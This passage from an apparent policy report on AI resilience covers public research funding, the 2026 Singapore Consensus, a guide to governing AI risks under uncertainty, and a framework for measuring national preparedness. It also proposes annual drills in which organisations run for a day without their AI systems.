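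Some public programmes outside finance pay for research on such questions. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and was then called the AI Safety Institute, announced £8.5 million in grants for systemic AI safety, with up to £200,000 per project in the first round. Breeden told MPs that the institute also works with the Bank of England on the risks that AI agents pose to financial stability. Grants can produce new methods, but a project that ends after a year or two cannot provide long-term monitoring of a sector, and a research institute cannot force employers or schools to supply data.

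Singapore's government brought together researchers, companies and officials in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a separate field of research alongside risk assessment, safer development and control, because a growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. Its proposals include monitoring AI across the economy and releasing AI systems gradually, as in clinical trials, to test their effects on mental health. It is a research agenda, so governments and companies would still have to fund the work.

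### Preparing for harms that nobody can identify

All these methods require someone to decide what to look for. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) presents a guide to a different approach, developed with support from Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. Ordinary risk scoring needs estimates of probability and severity, which nobody can make reliably for many AI risks. The guide therefore advises governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and preserve the ability to adapt as knowledge improves.

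A health service whose hospitals all use one diagnostic model could follow Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions by keeping its doctors in practice and avoiding contracts that are expensive to leave. It could also limit the spread of a fault by giving each new version to 5% of hospitals a month before the others. None of these measures requires anyone to know what will go wrong. But the staggered release helps only if the fault becomes noticeable within the month, so it would do little against a slow loss of skill among doctors.

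*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) attempts to measure how well prepared a country is. It distinguishes the country's vulnerability (the background conditions that expose it to harm), its coping capacity (the means to respond immediately after a shock) and its adaptive capacity (policies that reduce risk over the longer term). For a cyberattack, the corresponding indicators might be the country's reliance on digital services, how quickly organisations install patches, and how many security specialists it is training.

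When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data, they found several possible improvements, such as larger stockpiles for health emergencies. But they gave no overall score, and they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough" and they had no comparable scores for other countries. Their detailed indicators cover two threats, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Only the general indicators, such as national income and the quality of public services, would apply to a harm that nobody has thought of, and these measure little that is specific to AI.

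This supports the common objection that resilience is hard to fund or test without a named threat. A minister can justify money for flood defences by pointing to a river and a forecast, but cannot show what money for unknown harms from AI would prevent, or prove afterwards that it prevented anything. Almost any spending could also be described as resilience.

Bank capital is the best counterexample, because it absorbs losses whatever their cause. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more of it without knowing what the next shock would be. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) partly credits the reforms since that crisis for how well banks have withstood later shocks. However, regulators still test capital against specific scenarios, and it protects only against financial losses, whereas a school cannot build up a similar reserve of judgement for its pupils.

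Other organisations, such as hospitals, newsrooms and tax offices, could partly address this by turning off their AI systems for a day each year and recording which tasks they can no longer do. The drill prepares them for an outage, a cyberattack, a supplier's bankruptcy or a court ruling that takes a model off the market, so nobody has to predict which will happen. An organisation loses some efficiency that day, but it can compare the results from year to year. If staff complete fewer tasks unaided each time, the comparison also shows a loss of skill that might otherwise go unnoticed.
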